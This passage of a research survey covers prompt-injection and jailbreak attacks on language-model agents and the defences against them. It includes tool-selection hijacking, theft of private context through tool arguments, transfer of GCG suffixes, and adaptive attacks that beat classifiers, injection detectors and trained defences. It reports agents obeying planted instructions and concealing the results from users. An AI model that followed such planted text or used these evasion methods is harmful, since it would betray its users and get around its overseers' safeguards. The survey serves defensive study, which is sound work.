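An agent that copies the text of a command doesn't always run it. In a command-line case, the attackers wanted the agent to run a command that copied a system file. In some early rounds, the agent wrote the command into a file as a comment, where it did nothing, so the attack failed. The attacking model needed eight rounds to find a text that made the agent run the command.

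### Choosing the attacker's tool

Some attackers publish their own tool and try to get agents to use it. The only exact string they need the agent to output is the tool's name, which is already in its list of available tools. If an agent had five suitable tools and was equally likely to choose each, the attacker's tool would have a surprisal of 2.3 bits.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) showed how strongly a tool's description can influence this choice. Agents with access to thousands of tools often choose in two steps. A search program first picks out, say, five tools whose descriptions resemble the user's request, and the model then picks one of them. Shi and colleagues wrote a description in two parts, one for each step. An agent using GPT-4o chose their tool 96.43% of the time on one test set and 85.14% on another, which had 9,650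 ordinary tools.

In a test on one task, the attack needed both parts to reach a 99% success rate. The part written for the search program, used alone, got the tool into the final five every time, but GPT-4o then chose it only 5% of the time. The part written for the model, used alone, got the tool into the final five 65% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 63% of the time. A plain order to output the tool's name succeeded only 4.14% of the time on the first test set, largely because the search program seldom retrieved a description that had little to do with the task. The models tested are from 2024, and the attack doesn't control what the agent puts into the call once it has chosen the tool.

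*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also targets the tool call's arguments. The attacker wants to steal the user's request, the earlier conversation or the list of installed tools. Only the agent has seen this information, so the attacker can't write it into the planted text. The tool's name and description therefore have to get the agent to choose the tool and fill in its arguments with the private information.

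Jia and colleagues trained a language model to write such descriptions. During training, a description scored zero if the agent didn't choose the tool. If the agent did choose it, the description scored between 1 and 2, with a higher score the more closely the arguments matched the private text. When the attacker wanted the user's request, the agent on Qwen-3-8B chose the tool for 92% of users, and the copied request had an average similarity of 0.99 to the original, where 1 is identical. When the attacker wanted the earlier conversation, the figures were 89% and 0.85.

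The request was easy to steal once the agent had chosen the attacker's tool. A crude attack that only told the agent to ignore other tools got its tool chosen for just 14% of users, but in those cases the stolen text still had a similarity of 0.84 to the request. Many tools need the user's request as input, so an agent passes it on readily. Longer conversations were harder to steal, and the same crude attack reached a similarity of only 0.57. A spy can learn a lot from an imperfect copy, so this goal requires less exactness than a bank account number does.

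Two rival attacks in the same tests used gradients to target the literal opening of a tool call, including the tool's name. They got the agent to choose the tool for 80% and 65% of users, far better than the 5% that Hofer and colleagues got with literal calls. The difference makes sense because the agent is already choosing a tool, and the attack only has to produce a short opening, with no address or account number to get right. Targeting a literal call can therefore work, but here it did worse than readable text and needed the model's weights.

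### How often current agents fall for it

More recent tests also cover agents that write shell commands instead of filling in JSON. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long command-line tasks, with 56 kinds of attack planted in files, program output and other places the agent would look. The agent's only tool runs whatever command the model writes. This gives an attacker more freedom, because many different commands can leak a password or create an unwanted account.

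A language model that read the record of each run judged 19.6% of the attacks successful on average, while programs that looked for concrete traces, such as a changed password file, counted 15.4%. The two measures nearly agreed on GPT-5 (26.3% and 25.8%) but differed on the newer GPT-5.4 (12.6% and 19.6%). In a comparison with human labels, the judging model tended to miss successful attacks, so the 12.6% may be too low. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut many of those runs short, so the score is weak evidence of resistance.

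Several other tests include fairly recent commercial models:

| Agent | What the attacker wanted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A specific action in a simulated workplace | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | A harmful action at the command line | 12.6% or 19.6% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | The agent's choice of the attacker's tool | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 | A specific action in everyday apps | Above 20% |

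The 22% comes from Jia and colleagues, who presented 100 malicious tools to Claude Code, a commercial agent, each in a list of 20. The last row is from Wang and colleagues. The rise in rates down the table doesn't mean that newer models are easier to attack, because the tasks, the attackers' methods and the number of tries differ.

The software around the model also matters. Nguyen and colleagues reran successful attacks, with the same model and task, in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which offer structured tools instead of a single command line. Only 102 of 456 worked again. Some of that drop would probably have happened in any rerun, because the researchers had selected only attacks that succeeded the first time and agents don't behave the same way every time.

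Refusal had very little to do with these results. In the command-line tests, no model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of attacked runs. Most failed attacks failed for other reasons, such as the agent ignoring the planted text or running into an error. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job, and it completed the user's own task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

The attackers ran into more refusals because they used safety-trained models to write the planted text. Wang and colleagues found that a GPT model did relatively poorly as an attacker, at 29%, because it refused to write such texts. In experiments by Hofer and colleagues, the writing model sometimes produced a text that warned the agent about the attack. An attacker who uses such a model may have to break its refusal first, even when the agent would have done the job without objecting.

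### Which parts the attacker has to force

The invoice thief's tool call brings together text from several places:

| Part of the call | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The decision to send the email | The thief's planted text has to bring it about |
| Brackets, quotation marks and field names | The model writes them from its training and the list of tools |
| "send_email" | The model picks it from the list |
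| The thief's address | The model copies it from the planted text |
| A covering message | The model writes it, in any suitable words |
| The invoice | The agent finds it in the user's mailbox |

Only the first row requires the attack to make an unlikely output likely, and the agent can express that decision in many ways. The address has to be exact, but the model can copy it. The invoice may have to be exact too, though the thief has never seen it and couldn't have written it into a target string. If the attack redirects an email the user had already asked for, the thief doesn't even have to make the agent decide to send one, and only has to get it to choose one address over another.

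This division is an inference from several experiments, since nobody has measured the parts separately on the same agent. It would help to know how many failed attacks end with the wrong address and how many with no email. Wang and colleagues' grader records this difference, but their published success rates don't separate the two kinds of failure.

The model can copy the address only if it can read it somewhere. An attacker who has to hide the address must force the model to output a string it hasn't seen, which Hayase and colleagues seldom managed from a random start, even with no user's task competing with the attack. None of the agent studies was designed to test this.

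## Transfer: which attacks carry over to other models

Attackers rarely have the weights of a commercial assistant's model, but they can download an open model, search for an attack on it, and try the same text on the commercial one. If it works there too, the attack transfers. Later results support only part of a rule suggested by research from 2023 and 2024, that attacks transfer if they break refusals but not if they force exact strings.

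### The evidence from 2023 and 2024

Zou and colleagues used GCG to find suffixes on two families of small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. They then tried the suffixes on five commercial models of the time, with 388 forbidden requests. These are the shares of requests that the models carried out:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
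| Request plus an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request plus one suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row contains the numbers people usually quote, and its scoring favors the attacker. It covers three separate suffixes and a longer one that joins all three, and a request counts as a success if any of the four worked. The joined suffix reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% on GPT-4, whose replies tended to be questions about what the long string of nonsense meant. For PaLM-2, the researchers also sampled eight answers and counted a success if at least one was harmful.

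Even with this generous counting, Claude 2 hardly ever complied. Zou and colleagues suggested that the suffixes worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so the two models may share weaknesses.

Hayase and colleagues tested whether exact-string attacks transfer. They searched for prompts on one open model and tried them on another, and the second model never produced the target string. This held from Vicuna 7B to Vicuna 13B, from 13B to 7B, and from Vicuna 7B to small models from Mistral and Google. The results within the Vicuna family are the most informative, because Zou and colleagues had found that suffixes for breaking refusals on Vicuna 7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models.

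When Hayase and colleagues used Vicuna 13B to shortlist swaps and then checked each one on Vicuna 7B, the target, they forced 38.8% of the strings, about half as many as when they used a copy of Vicuna 7B for the shortlist. One model's gradients or losses are therefore a rough guide to another's, but the attacker has to keep correcting the search with results from the target.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

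Hayase and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, programs that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. An untargeted attack alters a picture of a cat so that the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "ostrich". Untargeted attacks often carry over from one classifier to another, but targeted ones rarely do, even when the list has only 1,000 labels. Attackers who can query the target classifier directly succeed nearly every time, using a few thousand queries.

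Breaking a refusal resembles an untargeted attack, because many different outputs count as success. Forcing a string is a targeted attack with far more than 1,000 possible outcomes. If a search raises the probability of each token in a 16-token target to 0.99 on the source model, the whole string appears 85% of the time. If the same prompt gives each token a probability of only 0.5 on a second model, the string appears about once in 65,000 tries. A refusal-breaking suffix that loses as much of its effect might still get an answer to one request in ten.

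A longer search may also hurt transfer. Zou and colleagues found that transfer to commercial models improved during the first half of a 500-step search and then got worse, even though the loss on the source models was still falling slowly. The later steps seem to have overfitted the suffix to those models. An attacker who is breaking a refusal can stop early, but one who needs an exact string usually has to continue until every token is right, and so probably runs more of the steps that hurt transfer.

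The comparison with classifiers is limited because a language model can copy text and follow instructions. An attacker can therefore simply name the target in the prompt, which wouldn't work on a classifier.

### Images

Bailey and colleagues could make LLaVA write an exact sentence almost every time by showing it an altered image. But between LLaVA and BLIP-2, another model that reads pictures, images made for one model never produced the sentence on the other.

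Bailey and colleagues then made one image for LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP, together. It produced the sentence 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but still 0% on BLIP-2. The loss on BLIP-2 did fall, from about 5 to between 3 and 4, which they took as a sign that adding more source models might help. If the loss is an average per token, as is usual, a loss of 3.5 corresponds to a probability of about 3% per token. That is several times higher than at the start, but still far too low to produce the whole sentence reliably.

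Exactness can't be the only obstacle, because image attacks with looser goals also transfer badly. In informal tests, Bailey and colleagues' attacks meant to make a model state a falsehood about the Eiffel Tower also failed on other models, although any wording of the falsehood would have counted as success. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a large study of images meant to break refusals on any request. These images transferred partially between models that started from identical weights and differed only in some further training. They failed when one model was trained in one stage and the other in two, even if both started from the same weights.

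The researchers suspect that an image gives the search too much freedom. This fits the fact that an attacker can adjust far more bits in an image than in a text suffix. With so many ways to succeed on the source model, the search may well find one that depends on details no other model shares. The attack would then fail on other models, even though the same freedom makes exact strings easy to force on the source model.

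*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the failures partly to the token-forcing loss. This loss can change so abruptly as the image changes that the search settles on an image suited only to the source model. The paper's method, UltraBreak, restricts the changes to the image, weights the target by meaning, and adds a term based on the model's attention. Image jailbreaks transferred much better with UltraBreak, but the looser target is only one of its several modifications, so the improvement doesn't show how much requiring an exact output had reduced transfer.

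### Does fixed wording reduce transfer?

*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether GCG's usual target, a fixed affirmative opening, prevents jailbreaks from transferring between text models. The search optimizes for every token of that opening, including the punctuation.

Models format the same kind of answer differently. When Yang and colleagues asked for answers that began with a heading and then "Step 1", Llama-2 put "Step 1" on the next line in ordinary type, while Llama-3 and Gemma left a blank line and used bold. A search that forces one model's format therefore pushes the others away from the formats they normally use.

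The researchers changed GCG in two ways. They wrote the opening into the prompt and told the model to start with it, and they counted only the first tokens of the opening in the loss. Each search used 20 requests and one Llama model. They then tested the result on 200 requests and seven other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are the average success rates on the seven:

| Version of the search | Searched on Llama-3 8B | Searched on Llama-2 7B |
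|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG target | 18.4% | 20.5% |
| Only the first tokens count | 14.1% | 18.6% |
| Prompt states the opening | 44.8% | 49.3% |
| Both changes | 50.3% | 49.9% |

Nearly all of the gain came from stating the opening in the prompt. Relaxing the later tokens did not help by itself, and helped mainly on better-protected models once the prompt stated the opening. For example, transfer from Llama-3 to Llama-2 rose from 4.7% to 21.0%, though the results varied a lot between runs.

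The winning prompts asked for exact wording more openly than the ordinary ones did, so this result doesn't prove that exactness hurts transfer. The other models also complied more exactly with the winning prompts. In the published examples, the new attack made each model begin with the set opening, while ordinary GCG produced titles, refusals and complaints about garbled text. A short exact string therefore transferred together with the jailbreak. Wording transferred poorly when the search had to force it without stating it in the prompt.

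Telling a model how to begin its answer is itself a jailbreak, so part of the gain may come from adding a second attack. In Zou and colleagues' tests, a similar instruction raised GPT-3.5's compliance only from 1.8% to 5.7%, which suggests that the instruction works well only with the searched tokens. But on GPT-4 the instruction alone reached 13.1%, and Yang and colleagues' full method reached only 13.5% on a later version, with different requests.

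The details of a search can affect transfer as much as its target does. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, also searched on Llama-2 and used the same benchmark and automated judge as Yang and colleagues. Their ordinary GCG suffixes succeeded on 72.2% of requests to Qwen2 and 73.8% to Vicuna, compared with 25.3% and 18.7% for Yang and colleagues' version of GCG. One difference is that Xiao's group used 20 tokens and Yang's used 100. Whatever the cause, the gap is larger than most of the gains either group reports for its own method.

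Xiao and colleagues' method replaces one 500-step search with ten searches of 30 steps. It continues the four most promising suffixes for another 50 steps each, then picks a winner, giving extra weight to the requests that are hardest to break. No suffix goes through more than 80 steps, which may help to avoid the overfitting that Zou and colleagues saw. The results for GCG were:

| Target model | Ordinary GCG | Ten short searches |
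|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43.3% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 44.8% | 56.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.0% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 5.8% | 7.2% |

Gibberish suffixes from a 2023 model could therefore still break refusals on a commercial model from 2025, though a lightweight one. The researchers didn't test any GPT-5 or Claude model. Gemma is older and smaller than Gemini but resisted nearly every suffix, so age and size are poor guides to how well a model resists them.

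### Agents

In most attacks on agents, including the GCG attacks by Hofer and colleagues, the exact part is in plain view. To measure transfer, the researchers took 20 task pairs on which these attacks had worked with Qwen3-4B and tried the same texts on seven other models:

| Model | Tailored to one task pair | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
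| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The attacks kept much of their effectiveness within the Qwen family, even on a model almost sixty times larger, but nearly always failed on models outside it. The need for an exact output doesn't explain this difference, because every model had to carry out the same actions with the same arguments.

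The attacks transfer poorly partly because the other models are hard to attack by any method. The best attack that Hofer and colleagues developed directly on GPT-5 succeeded only 4.7% of the time, so a transfer rate below 2% is a smaller drop than it appears in the table. They also searched on a single source model, and they note that using several might help. When Zou and colleagues added Guanaco to their search, the success rate on Claude 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6%, although the rate on GPT-4 fell slightly.

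Attacks from AutoInject, which trains a small language model to write them, transferred more easily between different companies' models. Chen and colleagues made attacks for GPT-5-nano on five pairs of user and attacker tasks in banking, with at most 260 queries for each, and then tried them elsewhere. In one test, they kept the attacker's goal the same and varied the user's task among 16 banking tasks. In the other, they used eight new pairs from all four AgentDojo settings.

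| Target model | Same goal, 16 banking tasks | Eight mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% |

On the eight mixed pairs, the attacks succeeded only 10.0% of the time on GPT-5-nano, the model they were built on, which is less often than on any model in the table. How well a model resists attacks in general can evidently matter more than whether the attack was built on it. Changing the tasks moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from nearly 0% to the highest rate in the table, so a single transfer rate between two models means little, particularly with only eight pairs.

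Much of the attacks' success may also come from the fixed message in ordinary English that precedes every AutoInject suffix. Chen and colleagues describe this message in one place as a direct instruction and in another as a longer note written as if by the user. Without a suffix, AgentDojo's direct instruction succeeded on 0.53% of all task pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its longer note succeeded on 23.60%. How much the suffix adds therefore depends heavily on which message they used.

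AutoInject repeatedly produced suffixes that combine unrelated words with "allelujah". The most successful one worked on 70 of 949 task pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 53 with GPT-4o-mini and 46 with GPT-4.1-nano, but on only two with GPT-5-nano. Chen and colleagues suggest that such words may be associated with compliance in the models' training data, and that the suffixes might come from examples they had shown the writing model. Here too, it is unclear whether the direct instruction or the longer note came first. The suffix helped a good deal on Gemini if the instruction came first, but may even have done harm if the note did.

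### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people tried to plant instructions for agents built on 13 models. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the target action, so most of these attackers also needed a specific result. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final reply to the user also had to hide what had happened.

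When the organisers replayed successful attacks on the other models, they found general strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. Attacks that force specific actions can therefore transfer between companies' models. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. They could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, and Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the attacks look more transferable than they are.

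The organisers also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the commercial models. Hofer and colleagues cite these as support for their finding that attacks on open models don't carry over. The organisers held back most other attacks and probably released these because they don't transfer, which weakens that support. For the same reason, the share of Qwen attacks that failed elsewhere can't be calculated from this set. The set still shows that attacks from human contestants can be as specific to one model as those found by automated search.

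### Meaning and noise

Hofer and colleagues argue that, in attacks on agents, the meaning of the planted text matters more than its exact tokens. This may also explain transfer. Models from different companies learn from similar text, so a sentence that one model treats as an instruction will probably affect another in the same way, while the effect of a nonsense string may depend on the weights of the model used to produce it. The failure of Hayase and colleagues' prompts and the improvement that Yang and colleagues got by putting the opening into words both fit this explanation.

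Nonsense suffixes have broken refusals on models from several companies, from GPT-3.5 in 2023 to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2026. Readable attacks often fail to transfer, because the second model may not act on their meaning. For example, claims of authority that worked on Qwen3-4B had little effect on GPT-5.

Whether an attack transfers probably depends on what the second model has to do for it to succeed. To break a refusal, a suffix has to weaken one general tendency, which developers train into their models by similar methods. Given the earlier finding that harmfulness and refusal have the same internal structure in five model families, a suffix that weakens refusal in one model could plausibly have some effect in another. Forcing a string that appears nowhere in the prompt requires the model to make a dozen or more separate choices correctly, and a small difference between models can change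 any of them.

If the string does appear in the prompt, the second model only has to copy it. Hayase and colleagues wrote starting prompts that just repeated the target, using a fixed rule and without consulting any model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct still produced more than a quarter of the strings. The rule that exact forcing doesn't transfer therefore applies, as far as anyone has tested it, to prompts that a search has fitted to one model, but not to prompts that simply state what the model should write.

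A useful experiment would take readable prompts that don't contain the target, such as a passage that leads naturally to a particular sentence, and try them on other models. If they transferred, a prompt's meaning would be enough for transfer. If they failed, the transfer of prompts that do contain the target would probably be due mostly to copying. No such passage exists for random targets such as account numbers. A thief who writes the account number into an email can try the same text on any assistant, but one who has to hide the number probably needs the weights of the assistant's own model, or at least a way to measure progress toward the output on that model.

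## Defences: what protects against one attack and not the other

A defence that looks for forbidden subjects may stop a request for help with embezzlement but miss an attacker's email asking an assistant to send an invoice to a certain address, because the email mentions nothing that developers train models to refuse. Defences that check where a text came from, or limit what software will do with the model's output, tend to stop the email but miss the embezzlement request.

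### Recognising harmful subjects

Refusal training often fails against people who know common jailbreak techniques. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no other protection on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks. The model blocked only 14% of the prompts.

Developers add content classifiers, which screen requests and answers for harmful material. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bug bounty in which outsiders tried to break the first version. They found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many forbidden requests. The classifiers increased the computing needed by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

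*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a successor that needs less compute. The first version checked answers in isolation, so it could miss a harmful answer written in code words. The new version checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A simple classifier called a linear probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute. The paper compares four versions, and human testers found the fewest serious weaknesses per thousand attempts in the final one. These are the developer's own tests, but the testers could change tactics when something failed, which makes the result more convincing than a score on a fixed list of prompts.

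Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks shows little about how it will fare against an attacker who has studied it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The automated attacks search for prompts that work by repeatedly proposing candidates, scoring the results and revising the best. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. More than 500 people also took part in a contest. On a selected set of tests, the contestants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

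Two of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds optimised text to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers retrains the model on adversarial examples. The best attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues didn't test Anthropic's classifiers.

An attacker can also target the classifier itself, in which case part of breaking a refusal becomes forcing an exact output. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy and a message, reasons about them, and gives a verdict in a fixed format. *Claudini*, the project in which AI agents wrote new search methods, looked for 30-token suffixes that would make the model skip its reasoning and output the "safe" verdict. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, the best new method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best published one.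 This attack requires the classifier's weights, and the attacker still has to get the model behind the classifier to answer.

Content classifiers can stop output forcing when the target is itself recognisably harmful, like the threats in AdvBench, but they do little otherwise. Suppose an assistant writes a call that pays 400 euros to a certain account. The call is correct if the user asked it to pay the landlord and the account is the landlord's, but the same call is part of a theft if the account number came from a forged invoice. A classifier given only the call must classify both cases the same way. A forced link to an unfamiliar website is just as hard to judge, because people legitimately share such links every day. To detect these attacks, a defence needs information about who chose the account number or the link.

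### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) adds a new message role for untrusted text to the chat template, and trains the model to follow instructions from the developer and user but not those in the new role. The application has to put emails, web pages and similar material in that role.

Each training example combines two unrelated tasks. In one, the user asks for a recipe for the dish named in the untrusted text, which contains the word "omelette" and a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred response is an omelette recipe, and the rejected response answers the yoga question. The original model writes the recipe from a version of the request without the yoga question, and the yoga answer from that question alone, so it doesn't have to be secure already.

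The training then makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. For an input x, a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, it minimises this loss:

L = −log σ( β log[π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log[π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the recipe and cuts that of the yoga answer to a hundredth of its original value. The loss then falls to 0.46, but the yoga answer is still possible.

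An earlier method, SecAlign, always put the planted instruction at the end of the untrusted text during training, so models learned to ignore the last instruction, which in many agents is the user's request. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way completed only 6.2% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, down from 59.8%. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning. With that change and the self-written responses, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks. The rise above 59.8% seems specific to this Llama model, which had often failed to produce a working tool call or had repeated its calls.

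These are the attack success rates before and after training. InjecAgent is another test of agents that use tools, and SEP and AlpacaFarm test attacks on ordinary text tasks.

| Test on the 70B model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SEP | 99.7% | 4.0% |
| AlpacaFarm, known attacks | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, GCG search | 98.1% | 47.1% |

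The first four rows use attacks prepared in advance, though the model hadn't seen them in training. In the last row, GCG searched against the trained model itself and still succeeded almost half the time.

The training isn't meant to stop jailbreaks, and Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues exclude attacks by malicious users. A user who asks for help with embezzlement types the request into the role that the model has learned to obey. The planted instructions in the training data also don't ask for anything harmful, so the model learns nothing new about forbidden subjects.

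### How the trained model was beaten

Several groups have since attacked Meta-SecAlign, with different access and different goals:

| Attack | What the attacker could use | Goal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten templates | Nothing beyond the template | A specific action by an agent | 0% to 3.12% |
| AutoInject | Repeated tries | A specific action by an agent | 21.88% |
| Nasr and colleagues' search | Repeated tries and the model's full output | A specific action by an agent | 96% |
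| Best earlier optimiser, tuned | Weights and gradients | One fixed word | 82% |
| Best optimisers from *Claudini* | Weights and gradients | One fixed word | 100% |

AutoInject, which trains a small model to write attack texts, can sometimes beat this defensive training without access to the weights. Chen and colleagues tested it on only the hardest AgentDojo tasks. The percentages fit seven successes in 32 cases for AutoInject and one for the best template, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. The agent did about as well on its ordinary tasks during the attacks as without them, so a user might not have noticed anything wrong.

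The 96% comes from a search over readable texts that Nasr and colleagues ran on AgentDojo, where the original paper had reported about 2%. They wanted to know whether the defence could be broken, so they gave the attacker plenty of computing power. Their attacker also had an easier mix of tasks and could see the model's output, which probably explains much of the gap between 96% and AutoInject's 21.88%. Both figures overstate the danger from a single email whose sender can't see the model's output.

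The attacks in *Claudini* show that the training also fails to stop an attacker who has the weights from forcing the model to output a chosen word. In 50 tests, the user gave an ordinary instruction, and a 20-token suffix in the untrusted text had to make the model output one fixed word instead. On the smaller 8B version, with a tenth of the computing budget, the best method succeeded 92% of the time. But a single word is a short target, so these results don't show that anyone can force this model to reveal a hidden account number. The tests also involved no tool calls.

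GPT-5.5's method, which starts the search with the target already in the prompt, did worse on Meta-SecAlign than the best earlier optimiser. The model's training may have made it less likely to copy from untrusted text, in which case the defence would weaken the easiest way to force an exact string. But the method may also just search badly when that starting point doesn't help.

Nasr and colleagues also tested StruQ, an older method that trains a model to separate instructions from data. The attacker had to make the model output a fixed phrase instead of the correct answer, and succeeded in every case they tested. Most of the texts that got past trained defences imitated instructions from the system.

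### Marking, screening and redrawing untrusted text

Some defences leave the model unchanged and alter or check its input. Spotlighting puts special markers around one part of the prompt so that the model can distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% against these defences with AgentDojo's standard attacks, but their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this attack, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

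Injection detectors are classifiers that look for planted instructions instead of harmful subjects. Adaptive search beat three of them more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The search had access to the detectors' confidence scores, which real attackers often lack. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, such as one saying that staff must delete a temporary file after moving a meeting. A detector strict enough to catch these would also block many real notes. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

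MELON tests whether the material an agent reads caused its tool call. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the material. If the agent makes the same call again, the material probably caused it. This check doesn't need to recognise a suspicious address. But an attacker who knows about the second run can write a text that doesn't trigger the call when the task is a summary. The search succeeded 95% of the time when it used this knowledge.

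*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns untrusted text into a picture of the same words before the model reads it. Developers teach models to follow instructions almost entirely through text, and use images mostly as things for the model to describe. When the researchers gave six models two conflicting instructions, one typed and one in an image, the models followed the typed one 2 to 300 times as often as the one in the image.

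They then tested the defence, called Pictionary, with two kinds of automated attack and 144 hours of work by seven human experts. They counted a banking task as broken if any of the attacks worked:

| Model | Untrusted material as text | Untrusted material as an image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

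The defence works very well on some models and hardly at all on others. It can also disappear as models change. Training three models on harmless instructions in images raised the success rate of attacks through images by 13 to 19 percentage points.

Pictionary also makes exact copying harder for honest users. On a software repair test, it lowered the completion rates of two of three models by 9 to 10 percentage points, because an edit has to match the existing code exactly and one misread character can ruin it. Misreading an account number would spoil a thief's attack, but it could also spoil a real payment.

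The same conversion of text to images may make jailbreaks easier. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues cite studies in which models refused harmful requests as text but answered them as images. They explain that following instructions and refusing harmful content are separate behaviours, and that both are weaker for images. A model is therefore less likely to obey a planted email shown as an image, but more likely to answer the would-be embezzler's request if it is shown the same way, so developers should be careful about converting a user's own words to images.

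### Banning one word

Defences against harmful content can fail because the developer's definition of "harmful" is wrong or because the system doesn't enforce it. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) removed the first difficulty by using an unambiguous rule that an output is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple".

Researchers wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make when mixed. Three 7-billion-parameter models initially avoided the word in only 11% to 15% of their answers to test questions. The researchers then trained the models to prefer answers without it, using the same type of loss as Meta-SecAlign. After training, the models avoided the word every time and still gave sensible answers, for instance by describing a colour between red and blue.

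When GCG suffixes were added, models trained to avoid a word did so in at most 3.5% of cases. The researchers trained them again with ten such suffixes included, and the models then resisted new suffixes made for the earlier version. But when GCG searched against the retrained models, they avoided the word in only 0% to 8.7% of cases. The training did make the search take more computation. On one model, the suffix grew from 20 tokens to 100 and then 300, and the search from 100 steps to about 500 and then 2,300.

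Kim and colleagues next added defences that act on the prompt, including a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds unusually hard to predict. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprisal per token, measured in natural logarithms. GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so their perplexity is very high. But an attacker can lower the average by adding predictable text. Kim and colleagues used a dull story about a shopping trip, repeated five times. For example, a 20-token suffix with an average surprisal of 10 per token has a perplexity of about 22,000. Adding 300 tokens that average 1 lowers the average for the whole prompt to about 1.6 and its perplexity to about 5, which is lower than that of much ordinary writing.

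They also tried having another model paraphrase each prompt, which normally destroys a suffix. The attacker can get around this by asking the paraphrasing model to copy the suffix exactly, so the attack on the main model starts by getting an exact string out of another one. In the third defence, the prompt included examples of refusals. This is how often the protected models avoided the word:

| Defence added to the trained models | GCG suffixes made without it in mind | Adaptive attack |
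|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0% to 24.2% |
| Paraphrasing | 99.6% to 100% | 10.2% to 37.5% |
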